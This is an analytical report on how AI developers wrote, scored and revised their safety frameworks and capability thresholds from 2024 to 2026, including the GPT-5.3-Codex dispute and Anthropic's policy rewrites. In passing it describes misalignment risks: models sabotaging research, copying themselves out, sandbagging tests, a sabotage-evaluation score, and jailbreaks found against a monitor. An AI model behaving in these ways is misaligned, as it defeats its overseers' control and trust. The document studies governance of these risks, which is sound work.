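OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests used as "canary thresholds". Passing all three is necessary for High capability but doesn't prove it, because the tests are simpler than real operations against well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. In one, it completed 12 of 15 exercises on simulated networks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability.

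OpenAI then added monitoring and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. According to Fortune (2026), it also delayed full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one of the monitors and found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI decided that its other safeguards were strong enough for it to go ahead and fix the jailbreaks later.

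All of those measures protect against misuse by customers. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, meaning that the model itself pursues aims its developer didn't intend, such as sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the framework probably required these safeguards once a model was rated High in cybersecurity and was in large-scale use inside the company.

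The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the framework the same way. It alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation on 10 February, along with OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" it had complied.

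In its defence, OpenAI said that the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It had explained this in a system card note on the day of the release, where it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High cyber model needed the safeguards for internal use. OpenAI promised to clarify its meaning in future versions of the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

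OpenAI's reading leaves the question open, because the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, who found that the model had not demonstrated the ability. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI itself saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the network exercises, and US government testers found that the model kept making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by Irregular, a security company.

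OpenAI also applied opposite defaults to the two halves of its condition. It used rule-out for cybersecurity, treating the model as High because it couldn't exclude the possibility, but rule-in for autonomy, leaving out the safeguards because it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability. If it had used rule-out for both, the safeguards would probably have been due at release even on its own interpretation.

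OpenAI did have some protection. It had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal risks. It believed the monitoring showed a low tendency towards misalignment. Apollo Research, an outside laboratory, also found low rates of deception. But the model scored 0.88 out of 1 when Apollo instructed it to sabotage AI research tasks, up from 0.66 for the previous Codex model.

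The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, given the earlier commentary and OpenAI's admission about the wording. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. A court might accept that the company followed an ambiguous text in good faith and disclosed its interpretation. If so, a developer could wait until a commitment became inconvenient before deciding what it meant. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

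In August 2026 OpenAI announced closer monitoring of its Astra model, covering all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. An alert could lead to an interruption. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also proposed expanding SB 53's requirements that month. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which gives some idea of the money and time a company can save when a duty begins later.

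### Caution that no tier required

Companies have also taken precautions that their frameworks didn't require. Before the release of ChatGPT agent, experts warned that the model might directly help trained biologists make known biological threats, and OpenAI took measures against this danger. Neither its High nor its Critical threshold covered the danger, because High covers help to novices and Critical covers experts only when they develop something new.

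Anthropic's restraint in 2026 had much larger commercial consequences. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, but because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, it gave access only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Mythos-class models did not become generally available until June.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of concern about cyberattacks, but its policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so the tests it ran under the policy don't explain the decision. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the model's system card, lists those tests, which covered chemical and biological weapons and autonomy. In a virology uplift trial, scores ranged from 27% for the control group to 68% for Mythos Preview working as an agent. That ratio of about 2.5 is almost the same as for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier, but the tasks were different, so the similar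 ratios don't mean the models were equally dangerous. People who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI, which did have a cyber threshold, released GPT-5.3-Codex to paying customers two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The comparison is imperfect because the models differed in ability, but OpenAI's threshold gave it a procedure for releasing a risky model with safeguards. Anthropic had no such procedure for cyber risk and chose not to make its model generally available.

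A company's leaders can begin a voluntary delay as soon as they are worried, before any test result crosses a threshold, and they can end it whenever they like. By 24 July, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's most capable generally available model was Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's policy had set no conditions for ending the delay, so outsiders had no published standard for judging whether June was too early to end it. SB 53 would have been little help, because the delay was never part of a published framework.

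## 2024 to 2026: what outside reviewers found in the frameworks

Outsiders can seldom repeat an AI company's tests, but they can read its safety framework and check what the company has committed to do. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposed a way to grade these documents in 2024, when only four companies had published one. By early 2026, reviewers had scored twelve companies' frameworks.

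### From letter grades to 780 scores

The rubric has seven criteria in three groups, and graders mark a framework from A to F on each criterion. Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it. Empowerment means that the responsible staff have enough time and money and that product teams can't interfere with them. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can find out the answers to both questions.

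A framework scores poorly on transparency if two people can read it and disagree about what the developer has promised. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed in this way about OpenAI's framework in February 2026. A good score also requires enough detail for a third party to carry out the framework independently.

The rubric came with sample grades for five hypothetical frameworks but none for real ones. It suggested getting grades from surveys of independent experts, Delphi studies (in which experts discuss their grades and may then change them), and auditors with access to confidential records. It advised against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise.

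In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised in March 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and also gave overall scores. They published the quotations and reasoning behind the 780 individual scores. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk.

A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it gives limited information, and 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher first scored most of the criteria, another first scored those about governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

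Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The table also includes three of the individual scores most relevant to when a duty begins.

| Company | Overall | Thresholds defined in words | Thresholds defined in numbers | How often it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
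| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues adapted it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their practices, and they call it aspirational. Three of them also helped write the paper that the criteria come from. They disclose that SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third.

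Comparing the companies with each other avoids some of these problems. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. Their abstract gives 51%. The difference comes from risk analysis, one of four equally weighted parts of the score. The summary uses 28% for that part, which is OpenAI's own score, while the detailed results use 39%, the score for the best practices of all twelve companies combined. The four parts average 54% when risk analysis is 39%, so 54% appears to be correct.

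### Thresholds in words and in numbers

The overall score depends little on how well a company defines its thresholds. Under the study's weights, numerical thresholds account for about 2.2% of the total and thresholds described in words for another 2.2%. A company that replaced every "significantly" with a well-chosen number would gain at most about two points for its numbers.

No company scored above 25% for numerical thresholds, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less. Magic and Amazon both scored 25%, though the texts of their frameworks are very different.

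Magic, which builds coding models, promised a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities and planned safeguards once a model exceeded "50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench", a public collection of competitive programming problems. The best public model on Magic's list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 48.8%. A model crosses Amazon's weapons threshold if it gives "material uplift", enabling a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Amazon says a controlled trial can measure uplift, but it doesn't specify how much uplift is "material".

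Magic and Amazon have the same score for nearly opposite faults. Anyone able to run Magic's model on the public test could tell by what date, at the latest, the company's duty had begun, though Magic also set thresholds on private tests that could trigger the duty earlier. But the public test measures skill at programming puzzles, and Stelling and colleagues objected that the choice of test seemed arbitrary. Its threshold works much like a compute threshold, as an early sign that a model needs closer inspection. Amazon's wording describes the danger itself, but its duty begins only after someone has gathered evidence of uplift and decided that it is material.

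Magic's description of dangerous cyber capability came closer to combining precision and relevance. One of its conditions is that the model makes finding previously unknown software flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. The reduction would be hard to measure, but two testers would at least be trying to measure the same thing.

Companies were even vaguer about how well their safeguards must work. None specified, for example, that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around a model's refusals may succeed, and none scored above 10% for numerical targets of this kind. Even a reader who could establish that a duty had begun would struggle to tell whether the company had met it.

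The frameworks are clearer about how companies make decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But the people who make these decisions rarely face an independent check. Eight companies scored 0% for having an executive responsible for overseeing risk, and seven scored 0% for internal audit.

Testing schedules varied more than almost anything else. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored 10% or less for stating how often they test. Naver, a South Korean internet company with the second-lowest overall score, got 90% because it promised to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Without a schedule, a company can delay finding out that a model has crossed a threshold, even if the threshold is precisely defined.

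### Whether companies draw the same line

METR's comparison of common elements describes the frameworks without scoring them, as do surveys by the UK AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Such comparisons are a useful check on the grades, because twelve companies could each write a precise threshold and still set it at a different level.

The companies disagree on which dangers to cover, and most monitor two to four. Stelling and colleagues looked for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and found all four only in Google DeepMind's framework. Cohere excludes radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, arguing that the methods for studying how likely such harms are remain immature.

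OpenAI, Magic and Amazon all have biological weapons thresholds based on help to non-experts, but the thresholds differ in what the model must help them do. OpenAI's is met when they can create a known biological or chemical threat, Magic's when they can synthesise an agent capable of causing a pandemic, and Amazon's when they can reliably produce and deploy a weapon. A model that helped novices make nerve gas could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Magic's biological one. If it helped them make a pandemic virus but not spread it, it could cross OpenAI's and Magic's thresholds but not Amazon's. The three companies could therefore follow their frameworks faithfully and still start adding safeguards at different times.

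Meta's threshold also depends on what its competitors have released, because it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A model may no longer meet that condition once a rival has released a similar one.

### Deriving a threshold from a tolerable risk

A company can choose a capability threshold without ever deciding how much danger it is willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues recommend starting with that decision. Their method has five steps:

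1. Choose the type of harm, such as terrorists acquiring a biological weapon.
2. Set the largest acceptable increase in its likelihood. This means weighing possible harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count, and deciding how to treat uncertainty.
3. Build a risk model, which maps the paths from a model's abilities and other risk factors to the harm.
4. Use the risk model to find the ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold.
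5. Find the safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit. These become the duty.

US nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way to determine which safety measures are adequate.

In an invented example, a company will accept an extra 1-in-1,000 chance per year that its model leads to a successful biological attack. It assumes that novices make ten serious attempts a year and would have almost no chance of success without AI. Each attempt can then have at most about a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. If an attack has four independent and equally difficult stages, that means a 10% chance at each stage, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The company therefore sets its capability threshold at a model that lets novices complete each stage one time in ten.

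The number of attempts is a guess. The threshold would be 5.6% with 100 attempts a year and 18% with only one. A hundredfold difference in the number of attempts thus changes the threshold only about threefold, which suggests that even a poor risk estimate can help to set one. Errors in testing matter more. If testers measure 10% at each stage when the true figure is 18%, the risk is about ten times the limit.

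The structure of the risk model is also uncertain. With three stages instead of four, the threshold would be 4.6%, and real stages are neither independent nor equally difficult. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are "still highly unreliable", so they want risk limits to inform capability thresholds rather than determine them. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits, but encourage companies to start experimenting.

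None of the twelve companies had completed the second step. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures describe how bad an outcome would be, but neither company states what probability of that outcome it would accept. No company demonstrated in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within a stated limit. Google DeepMind came closest, with a score of 50%, because it gave reasons for matching particular security levels to particular abilities.

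### False confidence and false precision

Pairing each threshold with a list of safeguards can suggest that those safeguards are known to be enough. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* warns that commitments based on weak evidence can create a false sense of security. It also allows that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

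The scores lend some support to this worry. Protection against a model that escapes human control was the weakest area of safeguards, with a median score of 6%. Any such protection depends on assumptions, for example that the model isn't deliberately doing badly on tests. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for stating their assumptions.

Developers answer, in effect, that they don't yet know enough to make precise commitments. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for misaligned models as "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and so sets no criteria for acceptable risk for them. Stelling and colleagues also cite Holden Karnofsky, who argues in his defence of the third version of Anthropic's policy that overly rigid commitments can distort the assessment of risk. A company that has promised to stop at a certain result has a reason to conclude that its model hasn't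 reached it.

This is a good reason not to invent a percentage, but it does little to justify leaving a threshold undefined. A company that can't defend an exact number can still publish a range, list its assumptions and name the evidence that would settle the matter. That would also reduce the false confidence, because readers could see how much the company doesn't know.

### Documents and conduct

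All of these scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company can score badly because its document is thin, and a company can score well with a detailed document that it ignores. xAI's framework, for example, committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests. Stelling and colleagues also give credit for a clearly defined threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model.

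Companies outside the five classed as frontier in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leading companies may be able to learn from them. But companies with weaker models can also promise more, because they are less likely to have to act on their promises soon.

The scoring involves judgement, and the results aren't always consistent. Meta scored 0% for numerical thresholds, yet the study's summary of the company lists more clearly quantified thresholds among its strengths. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

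Stelling and colleagues found some real gaps in the frameworks. They criticised Anthropic for not explaining why it gave cyber operations a lower priority than other dangers, and Anthropic still had no cyber threshold when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They also found that OpenAI had not explicitly tied its safeguards against misaligned models to specific capability thresholds. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centred on this omission.

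The scores are much less useful for predicting what a company will do. Anthropic and OpenAI scored one point apart, yet Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Stelling and colleagues suggest that later research could use model reports, case studies and interviews to compare commitments with practice.

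## 2025 and 2026: thresholds and duties rewritten as models came near them

Anthropic revised its policy seven times between March 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind released version 3 of its own that September and version 3.1 in 2026. Several revisions took effect shortly before or after the company released a model that the old wording would have covered. Critics say that companies change a threshold when it starts to constrain them. The companies answer that they defined the early thresholds badly, and that no developer can keep to strict ones if others do not.

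| Date | Revision | Models at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks from release |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's second framework removes two levels and the persuasion category, and adds a clause on competitors | o3, released the next day |
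| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 narrows the insiders that ASL-3 security must stop | Claude Opus 4, eight days from release |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, past an early warning for weapons since August |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 drops further ASLs and the commitment to pause | Claude Opus 4.6; Claude Mythos Preview followed in April |
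| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 states that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review | Claude Mythos Preview, open only to selected organisations |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 redraws the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mythos-class models, generally available from June |
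| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 changes the AI R&D threshold and the rules on redacting Risk Reports | Claude Opus 5, whose system card is dated 24 July |

Version 3.4 was still current on 12 November 2026, when Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) linked to it as Anthropic's policy. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in a 2 November filing, the company warned investors that it could soon meet one of the policy's thresholds and said that it might rewrite the policy. Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

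### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

ASL-3 security is supposed to stop attackers who don't work for a government from stealing a model's weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard did not cover were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees under a foreign government's control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. From 14 May, the standard therefore no longer covered an engineer who has access to the weights, knows the security systems well and wants to sell a copy. Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model on 22 May.

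The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reason. The danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak more likely than theft to cause this. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The argument has a gap, because a single thief could give everyone an unguarded copy by posting the weights online.

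Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, has given a more practical explanation. Some staff thought ASL-3 had to protect against skilled employees with access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. The amendment therefore removed a requirement that Anthropic probably couldn't have met by the release date. Under the old wording, the company would have had to delay the model or find interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

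Anthropic's revision of 31 March, version 2.1, had similar timing. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. Version 2.1 dropped the commitment to have the next level's tests ready in advance, on the grounds that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It kept part of the promise by describing the next weapons threshold. When Claude Opus 4 came out, the policy contained no details of the ASL-4 safeguards, only a statement that they would follow "in a future update". Anthropic abolished ASL-4 in the next update, nine months after the release.

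### From required safeguards to a duty to argue

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. When the evidence was unclear, the default was to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless Anthropic could rule that out.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with a table that lists, for each threshold, the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". These recommendations include security at roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which would protect model weights against state-level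 thieves. GovAI points out that the old policy had presented some of these measures as Anthropic's own commitments.

Anthropic still uses ASL-3 as a name for safeguards it already has. For more capable models, it no longer lists controls but recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its systems won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. It says that fixing a list in advance had proved "overly rigid". An argument can address dangers that nobody foresaw when the list was written, but it is much harder to enforce. An auditor can check whether two people must approve access to the weights, while deciding whether an argument is strong takes expertise and a judge whom both sides accept.

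At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make these judgments. The board and the trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model over the AI R&D threshold and the company has redacted the report so heavily that readers can't assess its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust can also demand an outside review.

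In return, version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will grade its progress publicly and try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. By 2 April, five weeks after the policy took effect, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Given how quickly it met them, both were probably close to completion when the company set them.

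Another goal was a better test of the Roadmap. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, and had only "moderate confidence" that it could build one by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this work in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

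GovAI thinks the new reports partly make up for what the policy lost, because no other leading developer explains in a structured way why it has decided to go ahead. Anthropic weakened only duties that had not yet begun, and GovAI notes that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards.

Version 3.0 also removed cyber operations and nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy. Version 2.2 had listed cyber operations as an ability under continuing assessment, with the discovery of new "zero-day exploit chains" (attacks that combine previously unknown software flaws) as an example. GovAI found no explanation for either removal. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of concern about cyberattacks.

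### One weapons threshold in three wordings

The threshold for advanced weapons and the duty attached to it changed separately. In May 2025, a model crossed the threshold if it could "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". The text gave three ways this might happen: designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes, or dramatically lowering technical barriers.

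In February 2026 the test became whether a model could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, acquire and use chemical or biological weapons. The potential damages had to be "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

Since May 2026 the test has been whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. To meet the test, a model must enable this team to design, test and spread a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

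Three invented models show the effect:

- Model A halves the time that a state laboratory needs to produce a known agent, but can't help to design a new one.
- Model B gives an expert-backed team significant help with a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, but the team still has to recruit a leading specialist.
- Model C replaces the specialist, and the resulting weapon could do about as much damage as COVID-19 did.

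| Model | May 2025 | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, faster production of a known agent | Over | Under, unless the agent could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Under |
| B, help with a far deadlier weapon | Probably over | Over | Under |
| C, a substitute for the specialist | Probably over | Under | Over |

Anthropic said it revised the wording in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The revision sets a higher bar for the model's capability but a lower one for the weapon, so it is not simply a relaxation. It is also more concrete, because assessors who disagree about what "significantly" means could still agree on whether a group of recent graduates still needs the specialist, though nobody could safely run the whole experiment.

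The duty changed much more than the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards for both release and security. It had promised to describe those safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold, so finding that a model had reached it could have stopped work for a long time. Since February 2026 the company's own plan has been to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them. Model C is over the threshold in both the first and the last version. Under the first, Anthropic would have had to develop a new level of protection, while under the last it mostly extends the protections it already has.

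### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 framework dropped the Low and Medium capability levels, which had never limited a release, and kept High and Critical. Removing persuasion as a risk category mattered more. Under the old framework, OpenAI could not release a model that was still rated High for persuasion after safeguards. Under the new one, no degree of persuasive ability blocks a release, and OpenAI addresses the risk through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them.

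OpenAI also raised its biological thresholds. In 2023, a model that enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat was High. Under the 2025 text, help to experts counts only at Critical, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous. A model that helped someone with no training create a known threat would have been Critical in 2023, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it except to make it safer. It is now High, and OpenAI can release it with safeguards.

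But OpenAI kept roughly the same wording for the part of the High threshold in biology that models were about to reach, which covers help to people with basic training. It applied that part to ChatGPT agent three months later. If the company had rewritten its framework to avoid the High rating in biology, it would have changed this part. OpenAI was still using the two remaining levels in August 2026, when it confined its Astra model.

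Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category, Google DeepMind's version 3.0 added a CCL for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Version 3.0 also rewrote the lower threshold for CBRN weapons, a month after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered the early warning for that danger. The earlier wording covered only attackers with few resources and left "significantly" and "substantial" undefined. The new wording also covers attackers with moderate resources, and it applies if a model's help would add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Read literally, it covers more models, since a small amount of help to many attackers can add up to a large expected harm. Google DeepMind didn't set a number, so it still has to decide when the harm is large enough.

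### Clauses that depend on competitors

All three companies have made their duties depend on what others do, in different ways. GovAI traces how Anthropic's exception widened between 2023 and 2024, well before version 3.0.

| Text | What competitors have to do | What the company may or must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Create an "extreme emergency", for example a clearly bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe | May loosen its own restrictions |
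| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, while pressing the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its requirements, under conditions |
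| Anthropic, February 2026 | Be clearly behind, or have strong safety measures of their own | Must delay its own models as needed |

OpenAI's conditions are fairly strict. It must rigorously confirm that the competitor has done this, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, stay more protective than the competitor, and publicly acknowledge the change, so readers would know if it used the clause. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on its interpretation of another passage instead.

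As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it could lower if others were careless, but under its 2026 clause it starts from a lower level and raises it if others are careful or far behind.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors have equally advanced models, and one competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic fears this situation most, but its policy wouldn't require a delay, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not all of its competitors are safe. Establishing either condition takes good evidence about rivals, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. The old policy's duties applied unless Anthropic could rule out a dangerous capability in the model, whereas the new duty to delay applies only if evidence about the market rules in one of the two conditions.

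Both conditions also apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those over the AI R&D threshold. A model that crossed only the advanced weapons threshold would not trigger a compulsory delay under this clause, however far ahead Anthropic was. A separate clause commits the company to a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but does not necessarily require it to delay until it has done so.

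### The case for rewriting

Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, adds reasons from inside the company. He credits the old policy with one real success, in that the prospect of ASL-3 got teams across Anthropic to cooperate on resisting jailbreaks. He argues that ASL-4 had no such effect because people don't work harder toward a goal that nobody expects to reach. Staff generally took ASL-4 to mean protecting the weights from state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in the time available without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

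It also affected how the company judged its models. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and declaring that a model had crossed one could have done the company great damage. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds, although he doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable judgments.

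He doubts that a pause by one company would have alarmed others enough to make them act. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it couldn't show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Given that uncertainty, he thinks outsiders would have seen a pause as a false alarm.

GovAI's researchers disliked Anthropic's update at first but came to accept it. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep its commitment to pause and follow it, keep the commitment but use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. The second option would have rewarded the company for understating how much risk it was adding, and they preferred the third. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic had let people believe its commitments were more binding than they were.

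### Did the lines move because they were about to bind?

Karnofsky largely concedes the point about timing in his account of version 3.0. He wanted to make the change before the last possible moment, which he thought might come fairly soon, because waiting until then would send a worse signal. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the old AI R&D threshold. The remaining disagreement is about whether it is wrong to withdraw a promise on learning that it will soon be burdensome to keep. Anthropic broke no rule by abolishing ASL-4, because ASL-4 had never taken effect.

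The collective-action argument explains less than Anthropic suggests. Version 3.0 describes careless rivals racing past a paused developer as a situation that "has not yet arisen", and the 2024 exception already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if it ever did. The fear of falling behind therefore can't by itself explain why the company gave up the strict default. Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is a better explanation.

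On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI R&D threshold, which fits that explanation. It might have been slower to say so under version 2.2, which required at least ASL-4 security at the nearest equivalent threshold. But a critic could point out that by the time Anthropic said this, much of the duty had become a recommendation to the industry.

Three weeks later, Anthropic slowed down on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation including compulsory testing and speed limits on AI that improves AI, and described steps the company was already taking. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones. It was also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve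 safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

The call for legislation answers one of GovAI's complaints, that a company which blames collective action problems should push harder for rules that bind everyone. The voluntary steps count somewhat against the claim that a careful developer would lose too much by waiting for others. But Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and a few weeks' delay is far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought ASL-4 might take. Anthropic's own wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless.

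Still, Anthropic could have promised a delay of this size in February without risking its position. It could have committed to wait a fixed number of weeks for each threshold, starting on the day it found that a model had crossed that threshold. Version 3.1 says only that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, so Anthropic decided for itself when the November measures would begin.

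## 2025 to November 2026: the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic reworded its AI R&D threshold four times between March 2025 and July 2026. On 10 November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold, but in a document dated 9 November it wrote that its newest model had not. Anthropic takes this capability especially seriously because AI that speeds up AI research could hasten every other danger in its policy. Its promises to delay its own work in certain competitive situations also depend on this threshold.

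### Replacing a junior researcher

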